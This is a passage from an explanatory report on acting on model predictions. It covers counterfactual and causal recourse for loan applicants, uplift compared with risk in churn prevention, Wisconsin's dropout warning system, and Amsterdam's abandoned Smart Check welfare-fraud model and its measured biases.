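The researchers propose listing inputs by responsiveness instead, the share of possible changes to an input that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that input scores 1, and age scores 0. A list of responsive inputs would be more useful to someone planning to reapply, but it would be a poor replacement for the legally required reasons. It could omit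 the main cause of the refusal, and applicants who couldn't get approved by changing a single input would get no list at all.

Naming a responsive input can still mislead applicants if they don't know which way to change it, or by how much. When Cheon and colleagues trained XGBoost on a more detailed version of the Give Me Some Credit data, one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get approved by earning at least 581 less, but not by earning more. Another, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have been approved if they had reduced that to 66%, but not to 55%. Neither could happen with the loan equation, in which more income always helps and more debt always hurts, or under FICO's requirement that predictions move in a sensible direction.

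### Does the change make repayment more likely?

The lists that Ustun and colleagues generated include some strange advice. A woman in the German data could get approved by reducing her loan from $7,432 to $912, repaying it in seven months instead of 36 and getting a telephone. One suggestion for a 28-year-old in another dataset included making one more payment 60 to 89 days late. The search correctly found changes that would change the models' decisions, but paying late does not make anyone more able to repay a loan, and getting a telephone is unlikely to help either.

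*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes a model's prediction but not the actual outcome, from improvement, which changes both. Its example is a software company whose hiring model favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more are improving if contributing makes people better engineers, but gaming the model if good engineers simply tend to contribute. The company's past data could look the same in both cases.

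Someone can game a model in this sense without being dishonest, by following the lender's advice or waiting for old missed payments to drop off the record.

Miller and colleagues show that lenders don't always have to limit a model to inputs that cause repayment in order to prevent gaming. An exam score doesn't cause skill, for example, but if studying is the easiest way to raise the score, people who want a better score will become more skilled. Whether a model encourages improvement or gaming therefore depends on both what causes the outcome and which changes people find easiest. They also prove that any procedure that reliably designs models to encourage improvement could be used to discover causes and effects, so lenders can't avoid working out what causes repayment by choosing a better algorithm.

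### When one change affects another

Counterfactual explanations usually assume that a person can change one input while the others stay the same. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show why this can produce bad advice. Their imaginary lender approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. Changing one input at a time, the applicant needs either $25,000 more salary or $5,000 more savings. But suppose that people like this applicant save 30% of their salary. The researchers would then calculate the effect of a raise in three steps:

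1. Work out what the savings rule leaves unexplained. Here 30% of $75,000 is $22,500, so the applicant has $2,500 from other sources.
2. Set the salary to its new value, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate the savings, which become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. Side effects can also hurt the applicant's chances. For example, changing jobs for a higher salary resets their length of employment, which may lower the score.

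Causal recourse searches for the action that takes the least effort once these side effects are included. Karimi and colleagues tested it on 50 refused applicants in the German data. Advice that ignored side effects required on average 39% more effort with logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. For a 32-year-old man, the ordinary advice was to wait six years, while the causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less.

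These savings depend on the researchers' assumptions about what causes what, their judgement of how hard each change is, and their estimates of the size of each effect from ordinary past data. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. A method that makes success likely but not certain needs only a diagram of which inputs affect which others. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left causes out because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain.

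### When the lender updates the model

Advice can also go out of date. Suppose the applicant in our loan example comes back a year later and asks for $14,000, but the lender has retrained its model and the coefficient for loan size has changed from −0.10 to −0.12. The score is now 1.0 + 2.0 − 1.68 − 1.6 = −0.28, so the lender refuses the applicant again.

Robust recourse adds a safety margin to the advice. The best-known method, ROAR, comes from *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). As described in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), ROAR finds the model that is worst for the applicant among all those within a chosen distance of the current one. It then adjusts the advice to suit that model and repeats both steps until the advice stops changing. If −0.12 were the worst plausible coefficient, the safe figure for our applicant would be $11,600 instead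 of $14,000.

The margin can greatly increase how much an applicant has to change. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) compared ROAR with its own method and found that ROAR's advice changed at least half of the inputs and could require up to 30 times as much change. With a neural network, the average change could exceed the distance between the two most different people in the dataset. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method, but advice that requires so much change would be useless to any applicant.

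A safety margin may also fail if the advice causes the model to change. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025), a company tells rejected software engineers to be more active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Applicants start using tools that generate daily activity automatically. Activity then no longer predicts skill, so the retrained model stops rewarding it and the company rejects the same people again.

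The researchers simulated this effect with several kinds of data, including college admissions. They had every rejected applicant follow the advice, then retrained the model on a mix of old and new applicants. In the college simulation, the acceptance rate of applicants who had followed ordinary counterfactual or causal advice fell by nearly 80%. This was a severe test, because the researchers had deliberately made a symptom of ability easier to change than a cause of it.

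The acceptance rate didn't fall for people who got advice designed to improve the outcome itself. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) had introduced this method, which looks for the easiest action that makes the person likely to be qualified, not just likely to be accepted. The method works only if the causal knowledge behind it is correct.

Applicants who genuinely improve can sometimes still be rejected. In a constructed example from the 2025 paper, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, so the company accepts everyone with a degree. It rejects people who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity. When these people then earn degrees, only about 18% of them become qualified, because they tend to be worse at working independently. Once they make up a fifth of the data, a retrained model rejects everyone with a degree and GitHub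 activity, including people who would previously have been accepted.

A lender could remove much of the uncertainty by promising to honor its advice. Wachter and colleagues suggest keeping the old model for people who have received advice, or agreeing by contract to approve anyone who makes the recommended change within a set period. The lender would then bear the loss if the change improved an applicant's score but not their ability to repay, so it would have a reason to recommend only changes that help with repayment. Our applicant doesn't need such a promise if the advice is to borrow less, because the lender can approve a request for $14,000 the same day.

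### Can recourse lead to more wrong decisions?

Applicants who follow ordinary advice change just enough to pass, which puts them where the model is least certain about them. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) prove in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that this increases the error rate of the best possible model, even if everyone who follows the advice actually improves.

In their main example, put in terms of loans, half of all applicants would repay. The model approves half of them and is wrong about roughly 12% of the people in each group. Suppose every refused applicant moves to the pass mark, where the chance of repayment is 50%. The lender approves them all and is wrong about half, so its overall error rate rises from 12% to 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 50% = 31%. If these applicants have raised their scores without becoming more likely to repay, 88% of them will default and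 the overall error rate will be 50%.

Fokkema and colleagues treat any increase in errors as harmful. That is reasonable when applicants have raised their scores without becoming more likely to repay. It is less reasonable when the refused group's chance of repaying has also risen, from 12% to 50%, because many people then get a loan they can repay. Whether this justifies the additional defaults depends on how much a default costs the borrower and the lender, which the error rate does not measure.

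The lender can also respond by raising its pass mark. The same people then get loans as before, so the advice hasn't helped anyone new to get one. If applicants would only have raised their scores, some of them now have to do pointless work to get their loans. If applicants really improve, some have to become safer borrowers first, so there are fewer defaults. For the lender, this is the best case for recourse.

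The researchers also tested ten models on three real datasets. Errors increased in most of the tests on census and home-equity data. On the census data, advice from Wachter's method raised the error rate of logistic regression from 21% to 30% but lowered that of boosted trees from 15% to 5%. The results for the third dataset, Give Me Some Credit, were too uncertain to show whether errors increased. Nobody knew how the people in these datasets would have behaved after following the advice, so the researchers used another model to estimate it.

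More recent work still relies on simulated behaviour. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses records of 10,459 home-equity applicants but simulates what happens when they act on the advice. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) tries to tailor advice to what each person is willing to change, but it uses no feedback from real users and generates the preferences at random. A lender could run a more direct test by giving such advice to a random half of its refused applicants, then recording how many in each half reapply, get approved and repay.

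## Acting on a prediction: departing customers and school dropouts

It is up to refused applicants to act on the advice they get, but in other cases the organisation that owns the model acts, such as when a company tries to keep a customer. Cloudera Fast Forward built a prototype to show how explanations could help companies do this. It used records of 7,043 cable customers, about a quarter of whom had cancelled their service, which businesses call churn.

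The prototype combined the votes of a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network. It used 20 facts about each customer, such as family size, payment method and monthly charge. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for predicting that nobody would leave. Nobody could interpret the combined model, so the developers used LIME to list the facts that contributed most to each customer's risk. They suggested that customer service staff use the list as a checklist of things to try to change. A side panel listed the top three facts that the company could change and how much each change would reduce the predicted risk.

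Suppose the panel shows that switching a customer to automatic payment would cut the risk of leaving from 60% to 45%. The program gets the 45% by editing the customer's record and running the model again, so the figure reflects how often similar customers with automatic payment left in the past. Those customers may have set up automatic payment because they already meant to stay, so persuading a dissatisfied customer to do the same might not lower the risk at all.

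Cloudera Fast Forward acknowledged this problem. It wrote that a company could use the explanations to keep customers if the model was accurate and the listed facts caused people to leave. It also warned that people are most likely to mistake a correlation for a cause when the correlation confirms what they expected. The prototype used only past records, so it couldn't show whether acting on the lists would have kept any customers.

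### Risk and uplift

Companies often send offers to the customers with the highest predicted risk of leaving. But even a perfect estimate of that risk doesn't show whether an offer would change a customer's mind. For that, a company needs to know the offer's uplift, the difference it makes to the customer's outcome:

uplift = chance of leaving without the offer − chance of leaving with it

Suppose an offer cuts departures from 60% to 58% in one group of customers and from 30% to 20% in another. For every 100 customers who get the offer, the company keeps 2 more in the first group and 10 more in the second. A company that ranked customers by risk would send its offers to the first group. LIME might correctly explain why that group's risk is 60%, but its explanation wouldn't show that the offer lowers the risk by only 2 points.

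The cost of an offer matters too. Suppose the offer is a $20 discount that only customers who stay can claim. In the high-risk group, 42 people claim it, at a cost of $420 for each customer saved. In the other group, 80 people claim it. Although 70 of them would have stayed anyway, the cost per customer saved is only $160. The Rotterdam School of Management describes a model that accounts for how much more customers would spend, and how much longer they would stay, if they received an offer, then calculates how many customers to target. In two field experiments, using this model was significantly more profitable than the companies' usual approach.

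A company can't observe the same customer both with and without an offer, so its records never contain anyone's individual uplift. It can estimate uplift with an experiment, as the marketing researcher Eva Ascarza did in a 2018 paper called *Retention Futility*. The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”* describes the method:

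1. Take a random sample of customers and send the offer to some of them, chosen by chance.
2. Train a model on the results to predict how much the offer changes each customer's chance of leaving. Ascarza used a type of random forest designed for this.
3. Send the offer to the remaining customers with the highest predicted uplift.

Ascarza tested this approach with two organisations. A North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal message, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Choosing customers by uplift instead of risk lowered the churn rate by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. Targeting the customers most likely to leave sometimes increased churn.

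Neither organisation ran the two kinds of campaign side by side, so Ascarza simulated them with data from the experiments, as Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*. The method is reasonable because the organisations had assigned the offers at random. Among the customers each rule would have picked, some had received the offer and some had not, so Ascarza could compare how many in each group had left.

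*The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* describes a separate field experiment in which an offer also drove customers away. A company encouraged some of its customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of these customers left, compared with 6% of those who got no recommendation. One plausible reason is that a message about prices prompts people to compare the company with its competitors.

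Ascarza's improvement didn't depend on anyone understanding the random forest. It came from running an experiment and predicting uplift instead of risk.

### When there is too little data to estimate uplift

A phone company can cheaply test an offer on thousands of people, but a school or charity usually can't. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used data from five randomised trials to compare the two ways of choosing people. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, small classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery.

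In most of the trials, people at higher risk benefited somewhat more on average, so targeting by risk would probably beat choosing people at random. But people with the same risk benefited by very different amounts. When Sharma and Wilder simulated accurate estimates of uplift by letting the model see part of the outcomes in advance, targeting by uplift worked much better than targeting by risk. This was usually true even if the policymaker cared more about helping the worst-off people.

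A real policymaker can't see outcomes in advance, and most of the trials had too little data to predict accurately who would benefit. Risk can therefore be a sensible substitute for uplift when an organisation can't run a large experiment. However, the people at highest risk aren't necessarily the ones who will benefit most.

### A correct explanation can point to the wrong cause

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* shows how an accurate explanation of a model could mislead a company that wants to know why customers renew their subscriptions. In this article from the SHAP documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers, so they knew what caused each one to renew. They then trained XGBoost on eight facts about each customer and used SHAP to explain its predictions.

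| Input | Pattern that SHAP showed | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None, though encountering bugs reduces renewals | People who need the product use it more and report more bugs |
| Discount | Bigger discounts, fewer renewals | Slightly more renewals | Sales staff give bigger discounts to people who seem less interested |
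| Advertising | More spending, more renewals | None | The company spends more on heavy users and after product upgrades |
| Economy | Better economy, more renewals | More renewals | No difference, because the economy is unrelated to the other inputs |

SHAP correctly described the patterns the model used. Those patterns would help the company forecast its revenue, but they would be a poor guide to increasing renewals. Managers who relied on them might cut discounts, even though in the simulation raising a customer's discount from 10% to 20% would increase a 50% chance of renewal to 50.9%. The patterns are misleading because of confounding, as in the pneumonia data, where intensive treatment made asthma look protective.

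Managers would probably question the idea that bugs please customers. The advertising result is more dangerous because it looks sensible, and it would be just as misleading if it came from a readable model. Dillon and colleagues point out that a company could easily act on it and discover the mistake only when higher spending failed to bring in more renewals.

The company could correct the advertising result without an experiment, because it has recorded everything that influences both advertising and renewals. Dillon and colleagues use a method called double machine learning:

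1. Train a model to predict advertising spending from the other facts that might affect it, such as usage and the time since the last upgrade.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same facts.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and check whether customers who got more advertising than predicted also renewed more than predicted.

They found no evidence that they did (p = 0.85), which was correct. The same method isn't reliable for discounts, because they depend on how much each customer needs the product, which the company hasn't recorded. The company could instead assign some discounts at random, so that those discounts don't depend on need.

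### Wisconsin's warnings about school dropouts

Schools face a similar problem when they try to stop pupils from dropping out. In 2012 Wisconsin launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, race and family income, to predict whether they would finish high school on time. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools got a list of their pupils, each labeled green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk. The system's models combined methods such as random forests and boosted trees.

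Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared predictions for about 215,000 eighth-grade pupils with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low risk did, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. The scores understated pupils' chances of graduating on time but generally ranked pupils in the right order, with an AUC of 0.80.

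The ranking was less reliable for comparing pupils from different racial groups. Among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, white pupils had a score of about 0.35 and non-white pupils about 0.6. A lower score meant a higher predicted risk, so a school that worked through its list in order would have helped these white pupils before non-white pupils with the same chance of graduating.

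To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils just either side of the cut-off for a high-risk label, a method called regression discontinuity. Comparing all pupils with different labels would have been misleading, because the high-risk pupils were already less likely to graduate. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to a pupil's score and gave a high-risk label if the total was below 0.785. A pupil with a score of 0.754 therefore got a high-risk label, while one with 0.756 got a moderate-risk label. Such pupils are almost identical on average, so if one group graduates more often, the label is probably the reason.

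Among 1,888 pupils very close to this cut-off, a high-risk label rather than a moderate-risk one raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimate for a moderate-risk label rather than a low-risk one was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The researchers included only districts that logged in to the system at least once a year, so districts that never looked at the labels don't explain these weak results.

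Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, and about 11% get a high-risk label. If the label raised on-time graduation by 4.8 points for all of them, roughly 340 more pupils would graduate on time each year. But the data are also consistent with no effect, and they provide little evidence about pupils far below the cut-off, who might need a different kind of help.

Randomised trials of similar systems have also been disappointing. Perdomo and colleagues cite a US Department of Education trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grades. The schools had struggled to put the system into practice, and one year was too short to measure graduation.

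### Knowing the school was nearly enough

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district, such as school size, average test scores and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils and looked at the 11% that each model ranked as most at risk. Of the pupils chosen with individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen with only school and district data.

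The researchers argue that helping either group would be equally effective. If a programme added 5 percentage points to the graduation rate of anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, it would produce about 220 extra graduates in either group, because each contains about 4,400 pupils.

The result depends on that assumption. About 1,720 pupils in the first group wouldn't graduate on time without help, compared with about 1,410 in the second. If a programme instead got one in eight of those pupils to graduate on time, it would produce about 215 extra graduates in the first group and 176 in the second, so individual predictions would be worth having. But pupils in the second group had better attendance and test scores, and the researchers suggest that they might respond better to help. Nobody has tested which is right, because that would require estimates of uplift.

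Using school data has other advantages. Anyone can understand a decision to send more money to the schools with the lowest graduation rates, and making that decision doesn't require detailed records about each child. Targeting schools also allows different kinds of help, such as smaller classes and better buildings. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was "much more actionable". Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. The main disadvantage is that struggling pupils in successful districts are less likely to get help.

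School data predict dropping out well in Wisconsin because rich and poor families tend to live in different districts, and the researchers warn against assuming the same of somewhere like New York City. Even in Wisconsin, the school a pupil attends can predict dropping out without causing it. The predictions are useful for choosing which schools to help, but they don't establish what would help. In the five schools with the most dropouts, over 90% of pupils qualify for free or cheaper lunches. If poverty at home keeps them from graduating, smaller classes may not help much.

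### What a readable model can add

To act on a prediction, an organisation needs to find a cause it can change, choose an action that changes it and estimate how much the action will help. A readable risk model is most useful for finding possible causes. Lipton suggests that interpreting a model can produce hypotheses for scientists to test. For example, if a model shows that pupils who miss many lessons often drop out, a school has a reason to try improving attendance.

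The model doesn't show whether a phone call home, free transport or a change of timetable would get those pupils to school. To learn that, the school has to try different actions and record what happens. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and collected no systematic data on what they did in response. The warning system ran until 2023, but its records can't show which kinds of help worked.

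A readable model trained on data from an experiment could help estimate the effect of an action, whereas the cable company's checklist showed only who was likely to leave. For example, a company could train a GA2M, the additive model with two-input terms described earlier, on the results of a randomised offer. A term combining the offer with how long someone has been a customer would show whether the offer works better on new customers or long-standing ones. Staff could then check whether the pattern made sense before spending money on it.

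When experiments are impractical, researchers can build assumptions about causes into a readable model. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) starts with a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable that has causes gets its own readable model, which uses only those causes as inputs. To predict the effect of changing a variable, the computer recalculates everything that depends on it, as in causal recourse.

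Zapata Gonzalez tested this on a simulated factory, using 8,000 production batches to train models of energy use. The number of workers had no effect on energy use, but batch size influenced both the number of workers and energy use, so the number of workers played a large role in ordinary readable models. The table compares two kinds of readable model, a GAM and a short formula that a computer found by searching for a good fit. It shows their errors, as percentages of the total energy used, on an ordinary test and when predicting energy use if every batch contained 300 units.

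| Readable model | Error on the ordinary test | Error when batch size changes |
|---|---|---|
| GAM using all inputs | 0.22% | 10.2% |
| GAM using the causal diagram | 0.15% | 0.41% |
| Formula using all inputs | 0.75% | 42.4% |
| Formula using the causal diagram | 0.14% | 0.34% |

All four models did well on the ordinary test, so it didn't reveal that two of them would fail when someone changed the batch size. Being able to read those two models wouldn't have helped a manager who didn't already know that the number of workers was irrelevant.

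The advantage was much smaller on four benchmark datasets with more complicated relationships. When predicting the effects of changes, models using a causal diagram had typical errors of 104% to 109%, compared with 112% to 116% for models without one. Always guessing zero on the study's standardised scale would have given an error of 100%, so none of these models would have been much use for making decisions.

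Zapata Gonzalez also gave the causal models the correct diagram in every test, and notes that nobody can fully verify a diagram in practice. A readable diagram at least lets other people see and challenge the assumptions. In Wisconsin, they could ask whether the arrow to dropping out should come from a school's budget, poverty at home or both, and what evidence would distinguish these possibilities.

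## Amsterdam's attempt at an explainable welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam chose an interpretable model and tried to use its risk scores to decide which welfare applicants to investigate, whereas Wisconsin used risk scores to decide which pupils to help.

Amsterdam had reason to be careful after an earlier Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. An algorithm had helped create the risk profiles, and the national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what Amsterdam did differently. It comes from a joint investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

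When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. Payments can be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check, flagging fewer applications, a larger share of which would contain errors. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city also wanted to keep vulnerable people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to return the money.

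### Fifteen inputs and 3,400 past investigations

Smart Check was an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), the type of additive model used on the pneumonia data. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* confirms that the city chose it over more opaque alternatives. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 inputs, including an applicant's total assets, number of registered addresses and any earlier benefits. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

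In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in a public database of government algorithms called the Algorithm Register, the city promised that the model would show which data had led it to flag an application. One employee would then check whether the application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit. The city also planned to train staff not to trust the model too much. That was sensible, since the experiments described earlier give little reason to think that seeing a model's reasons is enough to help people reject its mistakes.

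In autumn 2021 the city presented its plans to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group of welfare recipients and their advocates. After the council's criticism, the city reduced the number of inputs and removed age. It also left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. An EBM makes this kind of discussion easier because people can see how each input affects the score. But much of the council's criticism concerned which inputs the city should use at all, and the council could have raised that about a black-box model too, given a list of its inputs.

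### Bias that the curves could not show

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
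|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

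The table implies that, in the investigators' judgement, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigating. When the groups differ like this, no model that wrongly flags anyone can equalise all four measures. Reducing bias on one measure doesn't always increase it on another, although Lighthouse Reports argues that it does. A perfect model would flag nobody wrongly, and it would flag 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones, a smaller gap than in the table.

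The analysts could not have learned any of this by reading the model's 15 curves. Suppose one curve showed that people with more registered addresses got higher scores, which might look reasonable. To find out whether this led to more wrong flags for migrants, the analysts needed the applicants' nationalities, which the model did not use, and the investigators' findings. With that information, they could have run the same test on a black box.

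The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

### Reweighting the past

To correct the bias by nationality, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. With invented numbers, suppose that investigators had found problems with 60 out of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 out of 100 Western ones. The city could make both rates look like 50% in this way:

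- Each non-Western case with a problem counts as 50/60, or 0.83 of a case, and each one without a problem counts as 50/40, or 1.25 cases.
- Each Western case with a problem counts as 1.25 cases, and each one without a problem counts as 0.83.

This would help to undo past investigators' mistakes if they had been too suspicious of non-Western applicants, but it would teach the model something false if the difference was real. The city admitted that its labels depended partly on subjective judgement, so it was hard to know which was the case.

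On the test data, the correction made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that needed scrutiny. But the city had not tried to correct the bias against men, which remained. It also had not checked whether the model treated parents fairly. Lighthouse Reports later found that full-time parents had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged before the correction, and that the correction had made this worse.

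Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, had warned officials about this kind of problem. He wrote that the correction might make the model fairer to migrants overall but leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### What went wrong in the pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The Algorithm Register dates the pilot to April–July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June–August.

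The model increased the number of investigations instead of reducing it, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It is unclear whether the two were compared on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check. If so, the city could only have compared the model's results with those from an earlier period.

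The training data probably explain much of the excess. All the cases came from past investigations, so more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flag only about 7% of people. In data where half the cases need investigating, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of applicants need investigating, the starting odds are 0.07/0.93, or 0.075, so the same evidence gives odds of 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, which is only about a 9% chance. The mistake would be in the model's constant, so all 15 curves could still look sensible. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could easily have fixed the problem by raising the cut-off.

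The new bias was harder to explain. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The city might have overcorrected for nationality, but that would not directly explain why the gender bias also reversed, since the city had never tried to correct it.

Chance may partly explain the difference between women and men. Suppose the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the women and 12.3% of the men (these rates are invented). A gap at least that large would appear about 12% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men. A longer pilot could have settled the question, but it would also have exposed more people to a model that might be discriminating against them.

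### How Rotterdam's model compares

Rotterdam used a much more complicated model from 2017 to 2021 to rank people already receiving welfare. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year on average. Its own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than random selection.

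The journalists needed nearly two years to get the files. Rotterdam released the code first and the model later. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in the code behind some charts.

To find out how gender affected the Rotterdam model's scores, the journalists made two copies of the data, one listing everyone as a man and the other listing everyone as a woman, and ran both through the model. If the model had been an EBM that used gender, they could have read most of the answer from a single term. They found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch. But they had no data on how accurate it was for each group, so they couldn't tell whether it wrongly flagged women more often than men.

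Amsterdam handed over its code and documents as soon as the journalists asked. Privacy law prevented it from releasing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals, which revealed the bias against parents. The journalists had to take these results partly on trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier results. The same arrangement would have worked with a black box, so Amsterdam's openness mattered at least as much as its choice of model.

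Rotterdam's programmers had written a test to check whether the model selected some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used that test. Rotterdam says it suspended the model after similar internal checks found bias the city could not remove. In answer to councillors' questions, the City of Rotterdam (2023) denied that it was working on a new version.

### Why Amsterdam stopped

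The Smart Check team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. He later told councillors that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot showing that the algorithm was heavily biased. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

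This was arguably a success for openness. Amsterdam published its plans, measured the results and stopped within months, whereas Rotterdam used its model for about four years. But the model's readability contributed only a little to this success. It let outsiders follow how the city scored people, but the evidence that ended the project came from counting wrong flags in live use.

Stopping also sent applicants back to caseworkers who, according to the city's analysis, were biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

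### Explaining a model and justifying its use

In March 2022, before anyone ran the model, the Participation Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In its *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the City of Amsterdam credits the council with "valuable input" and notes that the algorithm was later discontinued, but does not mention that the council had asked for this.

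The city could not answer the council's objection by explaining the model. If it had truthfully told an applicant that having received benefits before had raised their score, the applicant could accept this and still argue that needing help twice is no reason for suspicion. To justify the flag, the city would have to show that such evidence is fair to use and that the benefits of investigating people on this basis outweigh the harm to innocent people.

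The objection would have applied even if the pilot had gone well. It is a weaker argument for keeping the old system, because caseworkers also investigate people who have done nothing wrong, and nobody can inspect their reasoning the way they can inspect the model's curves. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living.

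There is also a legal dispute about when a government may profile people at all. After the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, the Dutch state's lawyers advised that using profiling to select people for extra checks probably counts as a decision based solely on automated processing, which would require specific legislation. The Dutch data protection authority disagreed. In October 2024 it listed five conditions under which public bodies could profile people without such a law:

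- They have investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination.
- They check regularly whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- A person meaningfully reviews each case before there are consequences.
- The profiling has no other significant effects automatically.
- The people affected can find out enough about it.

A readable model helps most with the last condition and perhaps with the third. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, argues that even meeting all five conditions may not be enough, partly because European human rights law sets further requirements. Çapkurt is vice-chair of Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission, one of the bodies that had approved Smart Check.

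### What the city did next

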